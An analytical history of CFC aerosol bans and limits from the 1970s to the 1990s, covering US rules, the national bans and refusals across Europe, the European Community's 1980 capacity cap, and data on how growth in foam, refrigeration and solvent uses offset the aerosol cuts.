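EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (1993), the preamble to a later rule, estimates that the 1978 ban cut CFC use in American aerosols by about 95% and eliminated nearly half of total US CFC consumption. The second figure makes sense only if it is measured from the mid-1970s, when aerosols accounted for more than half of the total. The 95% must therefore include the decline before the ban.

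Aerosols released 511 million pounds of CFCs in 1973, and a 95% cut would leave about 26 million. Releases had already fallen to about 300 million pounds in 1977, so some 210 million pounds of the reduction came before the federal rules took effect and about 275 million came afterwards. By this rough calculation, the ban accounts for somewhat more than half of the fall, and perhaps for some of the earlier reduction too, since companies knew it was coming.

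The FDA estimated that an 18-month phase-out would eliminate about 1,700 jobs, mostly at companies that filled cans or made valves and containers. That is less than 1% of the 200,000 jobs that a DuPont spokesman had attributed to CFC-related industries. The FDA thought the companies that marketed the sprays would bear most of the cost, through lost sales, whereas the EPA expected marketers to switch without significant expense and thought chemical manufacturers and fillers would suffer. Both agencies worried about small contract fillers, some of which would struggle to raise the money to convert their lines to hydrocarbons. The FDA accepted that a few might go out of business.

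A shortage of pumps was another concern. American factories made about 300 million a year and could perhaps double their output annually, but that would not be enough at first. The FDA suggested that companies sell refills, so that one pump could serve two or three bottles of hair spray.

The savings from cheaper propellants, which the agencies forecast in 1977 and SC Johnson later reported, should be set against the costs. One chemical manufacturer predicted that companies would keep these savings to recover their own costs. The FDA replied that the cosmetics industry had too many competing firms for this to happen. Even if it did, the FDA said, the companies' losses would be smaller, so the overall cost to the economy would be about the same.

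The substitutes also had risks. Some companies added methylene chloride to hydrocarbon propellants, partly to make them less flammable. Methylene chloride had caused mutations in laboratory tests, and Dow Chemical and the National Cancer Institute were testing whether it also caused cancer. The industry had hoped to use HCFC-22 and HCFC-142b, which the ban did not cover. But both caused mutations in bacteria, and DuPont and Allied Chemical advised against putting them in consumer sprays until further tests showed they were safe. Commenters asked the FDA to postpone the ban until December 1980 so that the tests could be finished. The FDA refused, saying that pumps and other non-aerosol products were already available.

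### How the 1993 rule closed the gaps

The 1978 definitions stayed in force for more than a decade. In 1990 Congress amended the Clean Air Act, and section 610 of the amended act required the EPA to ban non-essential products that release CFCs, including some that Congress named. The EPA issued the resulting rule in January 1993.

The new rule covered "all aerosol products and pressurized dispensers containing chlorofluorocarbons", apart from a list of exceptions, so the ban now extended beyond propellants to CFCs used as solvents or active ingredients. It also applied to sale and distribution in interstate commerce, whereas the 1978 rules had allowed existing stock to be sold.

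The ban on CFC noise horns and plastic party streamers took effect on 16 February 1993. Horns had presumably escaped the old definition because they expel only gas. On the same date, the EPA restricted sales of CFC cleaning fluids for electronic and photographic equipment to commercial users. Bans on the remaining CFC aerosols and on flexible and packaging foams made with CFCs followed on 17 January 1994. The exceptions to the aerosol ban did not include freeze sprays, the kind of product the EPA had used in 1978 as an example of a legal aerosol.

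The broad exemptions of 1978 also shrank. Among aircraft maintenance sprays, only lubricants, coatings and cleaning fluids could still contain CFC-11 or CFC-113. None could still contain CFC-12, which had supplied the pressure in the standard CFC spray. Electrical sprays could contain CFC-12 only if it was not the propellant. A few specialised products kept an exception, including certain medical devices, sprays for preserving documents and a red-pepper spray for repelling bears.

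By this time other measures were having much of the same effect. Congress had taxed CFCs since January 1990, and EPA noted that American production of CFCs and the other most damaging chemicals was already more than 40% below the Montreal Protocol's limits. In November 1992 the parties had agreed to end CFC production for all but essential uses by 1996, so the wider definition could have an effect for only about two years.

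## Which countries followed and which refused

Sweden, Canada, Norway and Denmark also banned CFC propellants in most spray cans before the Montreal Protocol. Together they made less than 3% of the world's CFCs. West Germany and the Netherlands, which made far more, settled for voluntary cuts and warning labels. Britain and France, which between them filled over half of the European Community's spray cans, refused to impose a ban.

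### The four national bans

Sweden enacted its ban in January 1978, two months before the American agencies issued their final rules, so popular chronologies call it the first country to act. JURIST's *Sweden becomes first nation to ban aerosols* dates the ban to 29 January, while Science Notes' *Today in Science History* gives 23 January. The law was aimed at CFC propellants, although JURIST describes it as a ban on aerosol sprays in general.

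Sources disagree more widely about when Sweden's ban took effect. In October 1978 EPA gave the date as 30 June 1979. The same month, Kendall, Bevington and Crayston (1978) gave it as 1 January 1979 in *Social and Economic Implications of Controlling the Use of Chlorofluorocarbons*, a consultants' study for the European Commission. EPA's date is probably right, because someone unsure of a date is more likely to write 1 January than 30 June, though Sweden may also have phased its ban in. On either date, the United States was the first country to enforce a ban, since its first restrictions began in October 1978, although Sweden had been the first to enact one.

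Canada began with a voluntary agreement. A government advisory committee endorsed Molina and Rowland's findings in June 1975, and in 1976 Canadian industry agreed to halve its CFC emissions. It met the target in 1977, according to Elrifi's *Protection of the Ozone Layer* (1990). In December 1976 the government announced that it would also restrict CFCs in non-essential aerosols, which then made up 70% of the Canadian market. Canada had only two CFC manufacturers, which made the negotiations much simpler.

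The Canadian rule followed in 1980 under the Environmental Contaminants Act, which let the cabinet regulate a substance that "may constitute a danger" to health or the environment. Like the American agencies, the cabinet did not have to prove that harm had occurred. Kendall and colleagues expected the rule to ban only hair sprays, antiperspirants and deodorants. A rule that bans only listed products does not need the essential-use test found in the American rules, because all other sprays stay legal.

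Norway adopted its ban in 1979, effective 1 July 1981. Denmark adopted one in 1984, effective 1 January 1987, and Rowlands notes that it also regulated CFCs in solvents. UNIDO, the United Nations' industrial development agency, dates the American, Canadian, Swedish and Norwegian bans to "by 1978", which is too early for Canada and Norway. It describes all four as covering all but essential uses.

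Denmark's ban came after most of the easy reductions. Denmark's use of CFC-11 and CFC-12 in aerosols fell 48%, from 1,824 tonnes in 1976 to 952 tonnes in 1979, according to figures its government supplied for UNEP's *A Review of Government Responses to Governing Council Decision 8/7B and 9/13B* (1982). By 1979, five years before Denmark adopted its ban, aerosols made up only 22% of the country's use of these two gases.

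### Labels and voluntary cuts

By October 1978 the Netherlands required manufacturers to label aerosols that contained CFCs. This left shoppers to decide whether to buy them, as New York's labelling law had done. In 1976 the Dutch government had commissioned a study of the economic effects of regulation, but it did not ban CFC aerosols in this period.

In West Germany the aerosol industry promised to cut its use of CFC propellants by 25% in 1979. The European Commission (1980) reported that sales of CFCs for West German aerosols fell 27.4%, from 48,200 tonnes in 1976 to about 35,000 tonnes in 1979, so the industry seems to have kept its promise. Swiss industry made a larger cut by the same method, putting 35.1% less CFC into spray cans in 1980 than in 1977. The Swiss government told UNEP that it had no adequate legal basis for a ban, but planned to introduce a ban, with exceptions, once parliament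 passed a new environmental law.

These reductions were similar in size to those American companies made before the federal ban. Voluntary agreements could evidently cut CFC use in spray cans by a quarter to a half within a few years. None of these countries came close to the 95% reduction that EPA later attributed to the American ban.

### How much production the followers controlled

By Rowlands's calculation, Canada made about 2.5% of the world's CFCs in 1974, or some 26,000 tonnes. Denmark made none. The companies in the manufacturers' survey, which covered more than 90% of world output of CFC-11 and CFC-12, had no plants listed in Sweden or Norway. If all four followers had closed all their CFC factories, more than 97% of world production would have continued, and an aerosol ban did much less than closing factories would have. DuPont opposed further regulation in Canada, arguing that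 Canadian action alone would make no significant difference to emissions.

The United States was the only country with a ban that also had a large share of production, and that share was shrinking. UNEP's *Background Factual Papers on Current Production Capacity, Use, Emissions, Trade*, an overview for a 1986 workshop, puts it at over 70% in the early 1960s and 34% in 1984, and attributes the drop to the American aerosol ban. But the share had already fallen to 44% by 1974, before any country had a ban, so the ban can explain only the later drop from 44% to 34%.

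### Why Britain and France refused

In February 1978 Lord Houghton asked in the House of Lords whether the British government would follow Sweden's example. Baroness Birk replied that the Control of Pollution Act 1974 already allowed the government to impose controls, and that it would first review the subject with the rest of the European Community (Hansard 1978). In December 1976 a minister had told the Commons that the decision would depend on the results of government-funded research (Hansard 1976).

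British models produced forecasts not very different from the American one. The European Commission's 1980 review compared three British models, which predicted eventual ozone losses of 11%, 13% and 16%, with the US National Academy of Sciences' figure of 16.5%. The disagreement was over how far to trust such models. British scientists objected that a one-dimensional model cannot reproduce sudden warmings of the stratosphere or the large-scale waves that move air around the globe. When they varied the assumed speed of vertical mixing in one model, its forecast ranged from 6 to 22%. The Academy acknowledged a similar uncertainty, with a 95% range of 5 to 28%.

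A British calculation also suggested that waiting would do little harm. If the world stopped all CFC emissions in 1983 instead of 1979, the peak ozone loss would be 0.6% instead of 0.5%. Guy Brasseur, who reviewed the science for the Commission, concluded that a five-year delay was acceptable, but he expected the problems with the models to take longer than that to solve. If he was right, a five-year delay would not give Britain the certainty it wanted before it acted.

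Commercial interests also weighed against a ban in the European Community. Spray cans accounted for 73% of the Community's sales of CFC-11 and CFC-12 in 1976, against 48% in the United States, so a ban would remove a larger part of the European market. But the OECD's figures for 1974 imply a share of about 70% in member countries other than the United States, only about 8 percentage points above the American share. The gap had grown to 25 points by 1976, mainly because American shoppers and companies were abandoning CFC sprays.

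Exports were another concern. Britain's were worth £70 million in 1975, when Denis Howell, the environment minister, warned that an aerosol ban could cause "a considerable loss to our balance of payments". An aerosol ban could have left exports of the gas alone, so this is a better argument against a limit on production. But a ban could still have affected exports indirectly, by leaving factories with more unused capacity. European plants were running at only about two-thirds of capacity, according to Rowlands, while American plants were nearly full. Kendall and colleagues put the European figure higher, at just under 80% in 1977, but calculated that an aerosol ban from 1982 would push it below 40%, too low for continuous production to be viable. They projected that the value added by CFC exports would roughly halve, presumably because partly idle plants would struggle to compete abroad.

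The effects on the wider economy looked more manageable. Kendall and colleagues estimated that a ban would eliminate at most about 800 of the 2,300 jobs in CFC manufacture, a net 3,000 of the 43,000 in the aerosol industry, and perhaps 2,000 in the mines and works that supplied fluorspar, a raw material for CFCs. Miners would be hit hardest, since most mines were in rural areas with little other work. The consultants thought three years' notice was somewhat short, but that the aerosol industry could adapt in five. Their findings support a slow phase-out with help for mining districts more than refusing a ban. But they reported in October 1978, when the British and French positions were already well established.

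Britain and France also suspected American motives, and Rowlands quotes the charge of "environmental neocolonialism". The two countries had jointly built Concorde, a supersonic airliner, while the United States had shelved its own supersonic project. American authorities then granted Concorde only limited landing rights. The first alarm about the ozone layer had concerned the exhaust of such aircraft, so officials in London and Paris wondered whether the campaign against CFCs was an indirect way of reviving the case against Concorde.

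The facts do not fit well with the suspicion that the United States was using the ozone issue to sabotage Concorde, though the suspicion is understandable. American CFC rules imposed costs on the country's own companies, including the world's largest producer. According to Jahn (1977), in *Report drawn up on behalf of the Committee on the Environment*, a European Parliament document, participants at the UNEP meeting of March 1977 largely agreed that aircraft had a negligible effect on ozone and that CFCs were the real concern, so by then such a plan would have had little scientific support. The dispute over Concorde may have made British and French officials less willing to trust American science, but commercial reasons alone would have been enough for them to refuse a ban.

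The two governments' refusal affected the whole Community because its Council of Ministers had to decide unanimously. West Germany wanted strong European regulation late in the decade, but the Council agreed only to a cap on production capacity and a 30% cut in aerosol use. A British minister told the Commons in December 1979 that there were no other plans to reduce CFCs (Hansard, 1979).

### Did the bans spread by example?

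The order of events suggests that smaller countries imitated the United States, though the case is weaker for Canada and Sweden. Canada announced its restrictions after the FDA said it intended to act, but five months before the American agencies proposed any rules, and Sweden legislated before those rules were final. Both governments knew what the United States was planning, but neither had seen a ban in operation. Norway and Denmark could learn from their neighbours' experience, so it is more plausible that they were following an example.

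A comparison of the countries by domestic production gives a clearer pattern.

| Country | CFC manufacturers | National measure | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | None in the industry survey | Ban | 1979 |
| Canada | Two | Voluntary cut, then ban | 1980 |
| Norway | None in the industry survey | Ban | 1981 |
| Denmark | None | Ban | 1987 |
| Switzerland | None | Voluntary cut | By 1980 |
| Netherlands | Two | Compulsory labels | By 1978 |
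| West Germany | Three | Voluntary cut | 1979 |
| Britain | Two | No ban | – |
| France | Two | No ban | – |

The United States banned CFC sprays despite being the largest producer. No other large producer followed, and most of the countries that did had no CFC industry to protect. But not every country without CFC factories was willing to impose a ban. Belgium had none, yet when Finland, Norway and Sweden proposed ending non-essential uses by treaty, its government replied that this "goes too far", according to UNEP (1983).

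Differences in public behaviour help explain that exception. Kendall and colleagues found considerable awareness of the ozone problem throughout the Community, and environmental groups were demanding early action. Yet European shoppers did not turn away from spray cans as Americans had. The Community's output of aerosols barely changed between 1976 and 1977, and Britain's rose every year from 1975, reaching 563 million cans in 1978. These totals include cans without CFCs and cans for export, so they are only a rough guide to public concern, but they do show that British manufacturers were under little commercial pressure to abandon a growing product.

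Cost, production and public behaviour therefore predict which countries followed at least as well as the American example does. Rowlands takes a similar view of the countries that refused, whose governments saw higher costs and smaller benefits, but he can only speculate that the followers made the same calculation as the United States. Only four countries followed, which is too few to separate the effect of the American example from the low cost of a ban in those countries.

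Bans elsewhere had some influence on the debate in countries that refused. Lord Houghton cited Sweden, and Kendall and colleagues relied partly on American experience when they concluded that European fillers could convert to other propellants. Jahn's committee, with British members present, voted unanimously in November 1977 for a Community ban. One of its reasons was that American companies would soon gain a technical lead in substitutes and European industry needed its own ban to keep up.

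In *Prohibition of the use of chlorofluorcarbons* (1980), the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe praised the countries that were limiting CFC sprays and accepted the case for precaution even though the data were inconclusive. It asked its member governments to require labels, support more research and implement what the Community had already agreed, but it did not ask for national bans. Several governments elsewhere were unfamiliar with the problem and told UNEP that "their ozone layer" was in no danger because they did not use CFCs. Canada, Sweden, Norway and Switzerland, which had set an example, later joined the United States in the Toronto Group to negotiate for a worldwide aerosol ban.

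## The European Community's 1980 aerosol cut and capacity cap

On 26 March 1980 the European Community's Council of Ministers ordered its nine member states to reduce the use of CFC-11 and CFC-12 to fill spray cans by at least 30%, and to stop their industries from adding capacity to make the two gases. With some clarification in 1982, these remained the Community's only binding limits on CFCs until 1989. At adoption, the cut still needed to meet the aerosol target was smaller than the previous year's fall in use, and factories could raise their output by more than half without breaching the capacity cap.

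### From the 1978 resolution to the 1980 decision

The capacity freeze was the older of the two measures. In August 1977 the European Commission proposed that the Council recommend a freeze to member states. The Council called for a freeze in a non-binding resolution of 30 May 1978, which also called for research into substitutes and for less leakage from equipment. The resolution set no target for spray cans.

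The 30% figure came from West Germany. In December 1978 it hosted a conference in Munich, where participants, including Britain, France and the United States, unanimously recommended a significant reduction in CFC releases as a precaution. According to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision concerning chlorofluorocarbons in the environment* (1979), the West German delegation then suggested to the Council that member states cut aerosol use to 30% below its 1975 level before January 1981. The Commission kept the percentage but changed the base year to 1976 and the deadline to the end of 1981. The new base year probably made the target slightly easier to meet, since the Community's output of spray cans peaked in 1976.

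Ministers reached agreement on 17 December 1979, and Britain had little to concede. Two days later, according to Hansard, a British minister told the Commons that the terms were in line with what his department had recommended in October.

The Council of the European Communities' *Council Decision of 26 March 1980 concerning chlorofluorocarbons in the environment* (1980) is based on Article 235 of the Community's founding treaty. The Council used this article when the treaty gave it no specific power, and had to act unanimously. The decision binds governments, not companies, and leaves each government to decide what "all appropriate measures" are. The aerosol target applies where cans are filled, so a country's total includes cans filled for export but not imported cans.

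The Council weakened the Commission's draft in two ways. The draft would have frozen capacity for chlorofluorocarbons in general, but the final text covers only CFC-11 and CFC-12. The Council also dropped an article that required governments to send in data by June 1982 so that the Commission could verify the 30% cut in each member state. However, it brought forward the first review of the policy from 1982 to the first half of 1980.

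### How the 1982 decision defined capacity

The 1980 decision neither defined production capacity nor gave a figure for it. This left room for dispute, because a plant's capacity depends on how many days a year it can run and on whether lines that sometimes make other products count. The Council of the European Communities' *Council Decision of 15 November 1982 on the consolidation of precautionary measures* (1982) supplied a formula:

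capacity in tonnes a year = full output in 24 hours × average number of days a year the plants can run

The number of days, which allows for normal maintenance and safe operation, averaged 332 for the Community's ten producers. This gave a total capacity of 480,000 tonnes a year, or about 1,450 tonnes a day. The total includes every line that was making CFC-11 or CFC-12 on 26 March 1980, even if it did so only seasonally. The Council did not divide the 480,000 tonnes among countries or companies.

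The 1982 decision also required governments to help the Commission collect statistics and reduce CFC losses from refrigeration, foam and solvents. The main result was voluntary codes of practice, which the Commission drew up with the industries concerned.

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the consolidation of precautionary measures* (1981) would have barred any increase in aerosol use above the 1981 level. The Council had asked for a proposal that consolidated the reduction already achieved, but the adopted text has no such limit. The legal ceiling therefore stayed at 70% of the 1976 level, or about 123,800 tonnes, which was 7% more than fillers used in 1981. The European Commission (1985) later stated in *Some Observations on the Alternative Control Measures Proposed for Article 2*, a paper for treaty negotiators, that the Community's rules prevented any increase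 above 1981 levels, although neither decision contains that rule.

### How much the aerosol target required

Richard Benedick, later the chief American negotiator on the ozone treaties, called the 30% cut "a trivial target". In a passage that Rowlands quotes, he said that European sales of CFCs for aerosols had already fallen by over 28% from their 1976 peak, mainly because of West German actions. If so, the decision required a further cut of only about two percentage points.

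The European Commission's annual figures came from the producers. The table combines those published in *Chlorofluorocarbons in the environment* (1983) and its 1985 update. The last column divides production by the 480,000-tonne reference figure.

| Year | CFC-11 and CFC-12 sold for aerosols (tonnes) | Change from 1976 | Production (tonnes) | Share of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 176,914 | – | 326,433 | 68% |
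| 1977 | 162,568 | −8.1% | 319,107 | 66% |
| 1978 | 150,424 | −15.0% | 307,033 | 64% |
| 1979 | 136,552 | −22.8% | 304,238 | 63% |
| 1980 | 126,442 | −28.5% | 295,718 | 62% |
| 1981 | 116,139 | −34.4% | 300,144 | 63% |
| 1982 | 111,712 | −36.9% | 288,979 | 60% |
| 1983 | 113,895 | −35.6% | 322,209 | 67% |
| 1984 | 114,657 | −35.2% | 310,193 | 65% |

(Figures from 1981 include Greece.)

Benedick's 28% matches the figure for the whole of 1980, but most of that year came after the decision. By 1979, the last full year before the decision, the fall was 22.8%. The European Commission's *Chlorofluorocarbons on the Environment* (1980) calculated that sales had to drop by at least another 12,712 tonnes to reach the target. That is about seven percentage points of the 1976 level, rather than the two implied by Benedick's figure. When the Commission proposed the target in May 1979, only half of the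 required cut had taken place as of 1978, the latest full year.

Even so, the target was easy to meet. Sales had fallen by 13,872 tonnes in 1979, more than the decision required over the next two years. They then fell by about 10,000 tonnes in each of those years, so the decision did not speed up the decline. Sales levelled off soon after the deadline, which may mean that the decision had kept the decline going, or that fillers had run out of products that were easy to convert.

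West Germany contributed less to the reduction than Benedick suggested. Its aerosol fillers cut their CFC use by about 13,200 tonnes between 1976 and 1979, a third of the Community's total reduction. By 1979 the other members had cut theirs by an average of 21% from the 1976 level, so they still had more to cut than the Community-wide figure implies.

It is not known whether each member state made the required cut. The decision applied to every member state separately, but the European Commission's *Chlorofluorocarbons in the environment* (1982) reported success only "for the Community as a whole". In 1980 the Commission had national sales estimates only for West Germany. As late as November 1988, a British minister said that no separate production and use figures were available for Britain or any other member state, according to Hansard (1988). A large cut in one country could therefore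 have offset a small one in another in the Community total.

The European Commission stopped near 30% because of the likely effects on fillers and CFC producers. Fillers that switched to hydrocarbons had to invest heavily in safety equipment, and factories in towns might not be able to meet local regulations at all. Small fillers would find this hardest. The Commission warned that going much beyond 30% would probably harm the CFC producers, which already had excess capacity and sold 45% of their output for aerosols.

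Dutch fillers had gone much further without a ban. By an industry estimate in the same document, CFCs propelled only 10% of the cans filled in the Netherlands in 1979, against 67% in West Germany, 68% in Britain and 70% in France. The Dutch may have made fewer of the personal-care sprays that were hardest to convert, but a gap this large suggests the other countries could have cut by well over 30%.

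### How much room the capacity cap left

If European plants ran at two-thirds of capacity, as Rowlands reports, their output could rise by half before it reached a cap set at full capacity.

In its 1985 paper for negotiators, the European Commission put plant utilisation at about 65% and calculated that output could grow to 1.55 times its level at the time. The Commission's figures for 1980 imply slightly more room. Producers made 295,718 tonnes that year and could have added about 184,000 more, an increase of 62%, without exceeding the reference figure. The production figures include some imports by the producers, but the Commission believed these were very small.

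Production of the two gases reached 372,000 tonnes in 1986, according to Hansard. This was about a quarter more than in 1980, though part of the rise may reflect the accession of Spain, which had CFC plants. Production was still 108,000 tonnes below the cap, so the cap had not limited total output in any year for which figures are available. It could have stopped an individual company from building a new line, but with a third of existing capacity idle, few companies would have wanted one.

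The cap also did not apply to other CFCs. Production of CFC-113 and CFC-114 more than doubled, from 23,524 tonnes in 1976 to 53,568 tonnes in 1984, according to the European Commission. The 1979 draft might have covered them, since it would have frozen capacity for chlorofluorocarbons in general.

### The case for a capacity cap

Rowlands calls the Community's action "mainly symbolic". Its defenders argued that a capacity cap was better designed than an aerosol ban because it covered every use of CFC-11 and CFC-12. To illustrate this, the European Commission projected in its 1985 paper that if aerosol use stayed at its 1983 level and demand for other uses grew by 3% a year, the companies in the manufacturers' survey would triple their output of the two gases before 2030. Eliminating aerosols would delay this by only a few years.

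On this view, a cap above current output was acceptable. UNEP's scientific committee had concluded in October 1984 that total ozone would probably change little over the next few decades unless CFC production grew several-fold. A cap at 1.55 times current output would prevent such growth and give industry time to adjust.

This reasoning fits the science of 1984 much better than that of 1980. When the Council adopted the cap, the US National Academy of Sciences was forecasting an eventual ozone loss of 16.5% even if emissions stayed constant. A government that believed this forecast had no reason to let production grow by more than half, but Britain doubted it and could regard the cap as an undemanding precaution.

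Economists had a further argument for the cap. In *An Assessment of the Economic Costs of Alternative Regulatory Strategies*, a paper from Britain's Department of Trade and Industry, Ambler (1986) explained that once demand reaches a cap, buyers compete for the limited supply and the price rises. The users who value CFCs least give them up first, and the higher price encourages the rest to recycle or look for substitutes. A ban on one use puts the whole burden on one industry, even where another could make the same cut more cheaply. But a cap has these effects only once demand reaches it, as Ambler acknowledged, and demand did not reach the European cap.

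The Commission also argued that a cap was easy to enforce because there were few producers and many thousands of users. This is a good reason to regulate producers, but it does not show that capacity is the right thing to limit. The Council could have capped the same ten companies' output instead, an alternative that Ambler mentions. Output is also easier to define than capacity, and the producers had been supplying the Commission with yearly totals since 1976. The Commission reported no particular problems in implementing the cap, but the producers had so much spare capacity that there was little to enforce.

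The Council could also start with a loose cap and tighten it later by lowering one number. Both decisions required reviews for this purpose. But the European Commission advised against a change of policy in 1982 and again found none necessary in 1983, by which time forecasts of ozone loss had fallen. In November 1985 the Commission postponed a full review until late 1986 to wait for new scientific assessments. The Council never lowered the cap of 480,000 tonnes. To have any effect, a reduction would have had to remove at least the idle third of capacity, and companies would probably have resisted scrapping plants more strongly than running them below capacity.

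### What replaced the cap

After signing the Montreal Protocol, the Community limited actual production rather than capacity. *Council Regulation (EEC) No 3322/88* (Council of the European Communities, 1988) covered five CFCs and three halons. It held each producer's CFC output to its 1986 level from July 1989, then to 80% of that level from July 1993 and 50% from July 1998. Similar limits applied to what each producer sold or used within the Community. For CFC-11 and CFC-12, the 1989 limit was already more than a fifth below the old capacity cap.

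The preamble to the 1988 regulation describes the controls in the 1980 and 1982 decisions as "of limited effect" and notes that they cover only two substances. The Council of the European Communities' *Council Regulation (EEC) No 594/91* (1991), which brought in a faster phase-out, repeats the description. The Commission's production figures support this judgement, although a legislature justifying a new law has an incentive to play down the old one.

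## How growth in other CFC uses offset the aerosol cuts

The European cap applied to every use of CFC-11 and CFC-12 but was too high to limit any of them. The American ban nearly eliminated CFC use in aerosols but did not restrict other uses. CFC use in foam, refrigeration and solvent cleaning grew, and by the mid-1980s the world was making about as much CFC as it had in 1974. In 1980 EPA proposed to limit production for all uses, but it never issued a final rule.

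### Why a ban on one use does not cap a chemical

A ban on one use lowers demand once. After that, total production depends on how fast the remaining uses grow.

Suppose that aerosols account for half of all CFC use and that a ban cuts them by 95%. Out of every 100 tonnes, 50 used to go into spray cans and 2.5 still do. The total falls by 47.5%, to 52.5 tonnes. To return to 100, the remaining use has to grow by about 90%. (If the exempt sprays stay at 2.5 tonnes, the other uses have to grow by 95%.) At a growth rate of g a year, the time this takes is:

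years = ln(100 / 52.5) / ln(1 + g)

The answer is about 13 years at 5% a year and 7 years at 10%. At 2% it is about 33 years.

If other uses would have grown at the same rate without the ban, production in any later year is lower than it would have been with the spray cans, even if the total returns to its old level. But the ozone layer responds to the total amount of CFC in the air, which a ban on one use does not limit.

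### World production and use, 1974–86

The yearly figures below, in thousands of tonnes, come from the manufacturers' own survey. The production totals are from *Annual Global Fluorocarbon Production*, compiled by AFEAS, an industry research programme. The four columns by use cover only CFC-11 and CFC-12, and add together two tables from the secretariat of the United Nations climate convention (UNFCCC), *CFC-11 Sales by End-Use Category* (2002) and *CFC-12 Sales by End-Use Category* (2002). The figures for CFC-113, the solvent that electronics factories used to clean components, come from UNFCCC's *Production and Atmospheric Release*.

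| Year | Aerosols | Refrigeration and air conditioning | Foams | Other uses | CFC-11 and CFC-12 | CFC-113 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | – | – | – | – | 813 | 46 | 858 |
| 1975 | – | – | – | – | 695 | 53 | 748 |
| 1976 | 432 | 155 | 112 | 52 | 751 | 60 | 811 |
| 1977 | 351 | 181 | 141 | 31 | 703 | 69 | 772 |
| 1978 | 307 | 187 | 146 | 41 | 681 | 79 | 760 |
| 1979 | 255 | 195 | 165 | 32 | 647 | 91 | 737 |
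| 1980 | 243 | 191 | 173 | 32 | 640 | 104 | 744 |
| 1981 | 222 | 195 | 185 | 37 | 638 | 109 | 747 |
| 1982 | 208 | 180 | 177 | 34 | 599 | 113 | 712 |
| 1983 | 212 | 201 | 195 | 39 | 647 | 133 | 780 |
| 1984 | 219 | 211 | 223 | 41 | 694 | 171 | 866 |
| 1985 | 220 | 212 | 231 | 40 | 703 | 187 | 890 |
| 1986 | 224 | 224 | 253 | 47 | 749 | 197 | 945 |

Output of CFC-11 and CFC-12 fell by 26% between 1974 and 1982, then rose by 25% over the next four years. Between 1976 and 1986, aerosol use of the two gases fell by 208,000 tonnes while all other uses rose by 206,000 tonnes, so total use hardly changed.

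Foams accounted for about two-thirds of that growth. CFC use in rigid, closed-cell foam, the kind used for insulation, nearly tripled, from 59,000 to 168,000 tonnes. Refrigeration and air conditioning added 69,000 tonnes. The manufacturers did not report car air conditioning separately. Some of the growth in refrigeration may reflect a change in how sales were classified, since sales for cooling jumped by 26,000 tonnes in 1977 while "other uses" fell by 21,000.

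Foam and refrigerators release their CFCs slowly, so the shift away from spray cans delayed emissions. CFC-113, however, escaped quickly because nearly all of it went into cleaning and similar short-lived uses. The survey's compilers assumed that half escaped in the year of manufacture and half in the next.

### Whether production passed its old peak in 1984

*Edward A. Parson. 1993. Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2011), a blog summary of a chapter by the political scientist Edward Parson, gives 1984 as the year when both American and world CFC production passed their "pre-ban levels". It does not specify which CFCs this covers or which year counts as pre-ban, and the date depends on both.

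For CFC-11 and CFC-12 alone, world production never regained its 1974 peak. It came closest in 1987, when it reached 807,000 tonnes, less than 1% below that peak. It passed its 1978 level in 1984, but aerosol use had already been falling for several years by 1978.

With CFC-113 included, the world total passed its 1974 level in 1984, by about 7,000 tonnes. Adding CFC-114, a minor compound which UNFCCC tabulates separately, does not change the year. But the margin is small, and the yearly CFC-113 figures before 1980 seem to be estimates based on a growth rate, since they rise by 14 to 15% every year and AFEAS prints only a cumulative total for that period. If the true CFC-113 figure for 1974 was above 53,000 tonnes instead of 46,000, the world total did not pass its 1974 level until 1985.

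CFC-113 also does somewhat less damage per tonne, and the Montreal Protocol counts a tonne of it as 0.8 tonnes of CFC-11. The total weighted this way also passed its 1974 level in 1985. The survey left out the Soviet bloc, so none of these dates is exact for the whole world.

For the United States, the claim is wrong if the baseline is the 1974 peak. According to EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988), American production of CFC-11 and CFC-12 peaked at 376,400 tonnes that year. The agency's figures for use and trade in 1985 imply production of about 217,000 tonnes of the two. American factories also made about 73,000 tonnes of CFC-113 in 1985. The total of about 290,000 tonnes was 23% below the 1974 figure for CFC-11 and CFC-12 alone. The claim could be true if the baseline is a later year, when shoppers and manufacturers had already abandoned many CFC sprays.

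Maxwell and Briscoe write that by the mid-1980s growth in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foams had more than offset the declines that the American ban caused. According to the manufacturers' figures, growth in those uses between 1974 and 1986 made up for only part of the worldwide fall in CFC sales for aerosols, and growth in solvents made up the rest.

### Why the record differs from the simple calculation

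EPA estimated that aerosols accounted for 56% of US CFC-11 and CFC-12 use in 1974. By 1985 they accounted for about 5% of a much smaller total. Aerosol use fell 95%, from about 211,000 tonnes to 11,000, while all other uses grew 24%, from about 166,000 tonnes to 206,000. Those other uses would have had to grow about 120% to offset the aerosol cuts fully. They grew about 2% a year, and at that rate total use would have returned to its 1974 peak around 2014.

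The growth rate is sensitive to the aerosol share in 1974, which EPA could only estimate. With the OECD's figure of 61.8%, the other uses grew by 43%, or a little over 3% a year, which is still far too little to offset the aerosol cuts.

The world total recovered faster because aerosol use fell less. It fell by 48% from 1976 to 1986, because Europe and most other regions kept filling spray cans with CFCs. Other uses therefore had to grow by only 65% to offset this, which they did in ten years, at about 5% a year. They grew by about 7% a year until 1979, not at all between 1979 and 1982, and by almost 8% a year after that. The recession of the early 1980s is the most likely reason for the pause. The pause made the aerosol cuts look more lasting than they were, because for three years no growth in other uses offset them.

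Even after the ban, Americans used more of the two gases per person than Europeans did. EPA puts American use at 0.91 kg per person in 1985, compared with 0.81 kg in the European Community in 1984. More than half of the Community's sales still went into spray cans that year. Excluding aerosols, American use per person was more than twice the European figure. The ban had removed the American uses that were easiest to replace and left a large market for cooling, foam and solvents.

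### Growth that would have happened anyway, and growth from low prices

Other uses of CFCs were growing before anyone restricted aerosols. Nangle dates the use of CFC-11 in plastic foam and of CFC-12 in car air conditioners to the 1960s. EPA estimated that aerosols took 81% of American CFC-11 in 1960 and 54% in 1970, so other uses were growing faster than aerosols, though both grew.

CFC-113 is the clearest case of growth that was independent of the aerosol cuts. Production rose by about 11% a year between 1980 and 1986 as electronics factories expanded. Spray cans had used mainly CFC-11 and CFC-12, so the decline in their use freed little capacity for making CFC-113. Japan, which had no aerosol ban, used more CFC-113 per person than the United States.

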